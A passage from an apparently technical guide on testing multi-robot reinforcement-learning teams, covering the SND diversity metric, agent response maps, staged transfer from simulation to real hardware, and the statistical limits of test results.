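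SND can also reveal a skill that the reward doesn't. Bettini and colleagues trained two simulated robots, one of which could shield the other from wind, to move in formation. When the researchers added wind, robots with separate networks learned to put the shielding robot in front, and they kept this formation after the wind stopped. Their reward returned to its earlier level, but their SND showed that their behaviour had changed. When the wind came back, they earned the maximum reward immediately.

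Robots in a team with a low SND can still do different jobs, because identical policies can produce different behaviour when the robots see different things. A high SND can have a drawback. Bettini and colleagues warn that specialists may be unable to take over when a teammate fails, which is another reason to test the team with a robot missing.

*Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) later made diversity faster to measure by comparing only a sample of the pairs of robots. In a team of 500 robots, which has 124,750 pairs, sampling a tenth of them cut the calculation from 15.5 seconds to 1.6. In a training run with 100 agents, the sampled value closely followed the value from all pairs. Another version of the measure compares only robots that interact, such as neighbours, but its value can be zero even when distant robots behave differently.

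*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in policy from differences in what agents sense, how they move, how they affect their surroundings and what reward they receive. This could help an engineer tell a robot that has learned a special role from one with a worn wheel.

The researchers calculated the right SND for the rowing boat in advance, but this usually isn't possible. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the target SND during training according to the average reward. This may improve learning, but it can't reveal a faulty reward, because it uses the same reward to choose the target.

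### 6. Map how a robot would respond elsewhere

A test run shows what robots do in the places they visit. The Agent Response Map of Mi and colleagues shows what one would do anywhere in the arena at a given moment. The program works as follows:

1. Freeze the scene and place a virtual robot at one point. The real robots can't detect it.
2. Calculate what the virtual robot would observe from there.
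3. Give this observation to the trained network and record its output, such as how sharply the robot would turn.
4. Repeat this at points across the arena and colour each point according to the result.

Mi and colleagues used a map of turning to find the lines between predators along which the simulated prey gathered. Turning changed sharply at these lines, which together form the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram. This diagram divides the arena according to which predator is nearest.

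The researchers checked this result in two ways. They first measured how quickly the turning response changed from point to point on the map, and found a rate of about 40 near the boundary and below 5 elsewhere. This confirms that the map's edge is sharp, but the figures come from the map itself, so they can't show that prey go to that edge.

The other check is stronger evidence because it compares the map's prediction with the prey's actual movement. The prey settled about 0.05 from the boundary in the simulator's units, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written flocking models. They drifted away from the boundary when the predators moved but returned within 30 seconds of the predators stopping. After a sudden push, they stayed within 0.15 of the boundary.

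A map can also show the critic's estimate of future reward. In the task where robots filled a shape, the estimate was at first highest in the empty centre. As the centre filled, the peak moved towards the edge, even when the researchers added noise to the robots' observations.

An engineer could use such a map to see where a warehouse robot would stop if a person stood in a doorway. The map depends on the virtual robot's assumed speed and heading, so the engineer should try several of each. It also can't show how teammates would react to a robot at that point, because they can't detect the virtual one. Mi and colleagues tested their maps only in simulation, so a map may be wrong about a real floor if the sensors there give different readings.

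### 7. Move to real robots in stages

A team that passes every simulated test may still behave differently on hardware. In *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026), two wheeled robots used policies trained in a simulator, without further training. One had to move a box that represented a table. Friction between the real box and the floor was relatively high, so the robot often needed several pushes and moved less smoothly. It still repositioned the box because its program kept replanning. The other robot's behaviour hardly changed.

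That trial left out some difficulties of a real building. Cameras tracked the robots and the box, and the dirt the robots had to clean was virtual. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), a survey, describes driving teams that also had to cope with communication delays and errors in their estimated positions. For robot arms, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) lists differences in movement, control rate and mechanical limits.

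Unfamiliar behaviour from other robots can also cause trouble on hardware, as it apparently did for Pasumarti and colleagues' racing drone.

Engineers can look for many of these problems before they risk a whole team:

1. Vary friction, load, sensor noise and delays in the simulator. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) added sensor noise and command delays before two four-legged robots worked together on tasks such as pushing a 6 kg box.
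2. Run one real robot with simulated teammates, and check its speed, turning and stopping distance.
3. Run two real robots slowly in a closed area, and have them meet at doorways and crossings.
4. Run the whole team without other people on the floor, then stop one robot in an aisle.
5. Let the team do a small part of the real work, with someone ready to stop it.

At every stage, the engineer should compare deliveries, idle time and near-collisions with the simulated results. If a measure falls outside the range seen in simulation, the engineer should find out why before adding more robots. A team that succeeds in all five real trials could still fail almost half the time, since a team with a 55% success rate would pass all five about one time in 20.

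### What testing can establish

The 3/N limit given earlier for failed attempts also works for collisions. A team that runs for 300 hours without a collision will probably average fewer than one per 100 hours, but only if future conditions resemble those in the test.

If the aisles were jammed for just three of those 300 hours, the same calculation would give a limit of one collision per hour of jams. If jams fill half the working hours before Christmas, the tests can't rule out a collision every two hours, which is 50 times the original limit. The engineer would have to create jams and test the team in them, because more hours on an empty floor would not lower the limit for jams.

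Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as a wet floor, a blocked aisle or a dirty camera, have more than a million combinations, which is too many to test. Eight carefully chosen tests can cover every combination of any two conditions, but they may miss a fault that appears only when three occur together.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes policies for single walking robots as often overcautious and brittle outside their training conditions. Teams have an additional problem, because each robot's surroundings include its teammates. If one robot reacts strangely to a wet floor, the others may face behaviour they never saw in training, even where the floor is dry.

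An engineer can accept a team only for stated conditions, including the number of robots, the floor plans, the amount of traffic and the versions of the policies. A separate controller should slow or stop the robots when those conditions no longer hold. For a new floor plan, the engineer must score the team on the team metric again and run another staged trial. After retraining, the engineer must repeat the whole procedure, because retraining can produce a different joint policy even if the reward is unchanged.
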